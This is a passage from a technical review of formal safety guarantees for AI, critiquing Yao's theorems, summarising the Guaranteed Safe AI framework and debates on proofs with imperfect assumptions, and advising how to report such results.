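Yao's simulation also fits badly with the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If safe policies took up no volume, the expected number would be zero. Yao presents the figure as support because it is small, but at that rate a random search finds a safe policy about once in 270 tries.

To extend the results from perfect safety to approximate safety, Yao uses another theorem whose proof contains a reversed inclusion. For example, the proof treats the policies with an error of at most 1% as a subset of those with an error of at most 0.1%, although the 1% limit admits more policies.

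Yao's result on verification is sound, but the abstract overstates it. Yao proves that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which implies that no efficient method works for every policy unless P = NP. According to the abstract, this holds "even for non-zero error tolerances", but the proof covers only tolerances smaller than one input's share of all inputs, which is $2^{-100}$ for 100-bit inputs. A policy within that tolerance can't fail on even one input. Random testing can check a looser tolerance, such as 0.1%.

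Hardness across all policies also doesn't show that the policy somebody has built is hard to verify. Yao also draws the computation needed for verification as growing exponentially. coNP-completeness doesn't establish exponential growth, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the usual reason for expecting it, is now false.

In other results, the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. One such result is that safe policies are extraordinarily rare, which follows from assuming that exactly one policy is safe. With 4-bit inputs and yes-or-no answers, there are 65,536 possible policies, so only one in 65,536 is safe under that assumption. But if only 4 of the 16 inputs are dangerous and any answer is acceptable on the others, 4,096 policies are safe, or one in 16.

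Another result, that training will almost never reach a safe policy, assumes as an axiom that safe policies form an extremely thin set. Assuming only that the set has zero volume wouldn't be enough, because training could still pass through it. An infinitely thin sheet across a room has no volume, but anyone who walks from one end of the room to the other passes through it.

Yao reports ongoing work to check the core theorems in Lean. Lean would reject the reversed inclusion, but it would accept the argument about training because its conclusion follows from the axioms.

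Some of Yao's claims hold up under all three questions. One is that for any finite set of tests, there is a policy that passes them all and then fails on an untested input. As with the catastrophic proxies of Cross and colleagues, the theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training is likely to produce it. The result is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it is far from a proof that alignment is impossible. Yao writes in a later section that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility".

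### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to build provably safe systems. Designers pair a world model with a safety specification, which defines the effects the system may have on its surroundings. A verifier then produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier by strength. The lowest grade for world models is to have no explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data. Above that come a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, causal models that experts have audited, and models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. At the top, the guarantee holds in every possible world and needs no model. Specifications range from none at all to one that covers everything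 people might want in every context. Verifiers range from those that give no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to formal proof.

Separate grades are useful because a strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. Suppose a flawless proof shows that the probability of harm over 100 steps is at most 0.1% in the world model. If the model's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 percentage points at each step, the errors can add up to 10 points. The proof then guarantees only that the real-world probability of harm is at most about 10.1%.

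Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the dangers people fear most. Proofs are about symbols, so they apply to the world only through an accurate model. For something like an engineered virus, the relevant biology is too complicated to model precisely, and nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. Kang and Kim add that people can't take for granted that the model matches the system, because an adversary will test that match on the deployed system.

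The world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow for a range of possibilities and the proof can cover them all. But the range has to include what really happens, and if it is wide enough to be safe, there may be almost nothing the system can do with a guarantee. The objection is therefore much weaker against a narrow claim, such as that a program never writes to a certain part of memory, than against the claim that an AI system will never help cause a pandemic.

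### Whether theorems with imperfect assumptions help

In an online discussion about AI safety, a sceptic of theoretical guarantees gave the example of an engineer who assumes that the forces on a bridge will never exceed some limit. The engineer proves from this assumption that the bridge will stand, but it collapses because of resonance, which the engineer hadn't considered. The sceptic argued that it is very hard to find assumptions that hold in a complicated environment, so people will either prove nothing or prove safety from false assumptions.

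A defender of theory replied that a proof covering all forces below the limit would also cover resonance caused by such forces. Resonance follows from the equations of motion, so the proof would cover it even if the engineer hadn't thought of it. This is an advantage of proofs over lists of known dangers.

What a proof establishes about a bridge depends on the loads it considers. If a bridge's damping is 1% of the critical level (the lowest level at which it would settle after a push without swaying back and forth), a force that repeats at the bridge's natural frequency can move it 50 times as far as the same force applied steadily. A proof that treats every load as steady can be correct about its model and still miss this effect, because the model leaves out motion. A proof that allows forces to vary over time has to account for it.

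The sceptic thought that confidence in safety usually comes from tests, but wasn't against theory in general. Informal arguments can also use assumptions that are hard to state mathematically, such as that a person thinking for a day is safe. The defender answered that one can state this assumption formally, as a claim about a function that a neural network can learn. The sceptic expected to find any link between that formal claim and a real network implausible.

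The defender agreed that trial and error is enough when little is at stake or the task is familiar. But on a mission to Mars, or with a superintelligent AI, the consequences of mistakes are too serious, and engineers need theory to know what their earlier tests imply. They can also calculate how much violating an assumption would change the result, then check whether the actual violation is small enough.

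In a second online discussion, one participant imagined a proof that training produces a safe system, based on equations in which training changes the system smoothly. But real training moves in small jumps, and at a point where the path could go either way, a jump might take the system in the direction the proof had ruled out. Another participant argued that a theorem can be valuable even if its assumptions are false. For example, a proof that some software would stay correctable in a world with Newtonian physics could be strong evidence that it stays correctable in the real one.

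Both can be right, because theorems differ in how much they weaken when their assumptions are slightly violated. The uniform-error bound weakens gradually as the error grows, while a tiny error in the discount factor can remove the guarantee for reward inference. A theorem like the uniform-error bound is still useful when its assumption is only roughly true. To rely on a theorem like the one about reward inference, people need either an assumption that holds exactly or a separate reason to exclude the bad cases.

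Participants also discussed theorems of the form "if X, then the system is safe". Such a theorem is useful only if people are more confident in X than they already were in the system's safety. If X is just a technical way of saying that the system behaves well everywhere, the proof gives them no further reason to think the system is safe. One participant thought finding the right theorem would probably be harder than proving it, which fits what happened with Li's definitions. Another preferred to start with weak assumptions that plainly describe the world, test the resulting theorems against experiments, and strengthen them step by step.

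### How to report a result

Authors can make all three questions easier to answer by saying who or what checked the proof. For a Lean proof, this means giving the version of Lean and the axioms that each theorem depends on, which Lean can list automatically. Readers could see from that list whether any theorem used Li's unproved claim about learned rewards.

Authors can also say which definitions a person has compared with the prose. Yanahama and Sannai propose the term "aligned Lean code" for code that has passed such a review. Authors can state any known difference that remains, as OpenAI did for the missing dimension. It also helps to try the definitions on cases with obvious answers. At least one interesting example should meet every assumption (the early FormalSLT theorem had none), and a plainly dangerous agent should fail any definition of safety.

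A summary of a proof should state the assumptions in the same sentence as the conclusion, along with the evidence for each assumption and the effect of its being slightly wrong. It should also include realistic numbers, which show whether a bound is vacuous. If a theorem shows only that a bad proxy exists, the summary shouldn't suggest that training will find it.

Suppose a developer trains a language model under a KL penalty and wants to cite the coverage theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues. A good summary would state the bound, its conditions, and how far each condition was checked: "At $\beta=2$, training on our reward model loses at most 0.1 in the penalised objective, provided that the variance of the reward model's error on the labelled answers is at most 0.01 and that no policy on the path between the two rewards makes any answer more than 10 times as likely as it is in the labelled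 data. We estimated the variance from 2,000 labels but could not check the ratio." It would be a poor summary to say only that "our training is provably robust to errors in the reward model", because that leaves out the size of the loss and both conditions.
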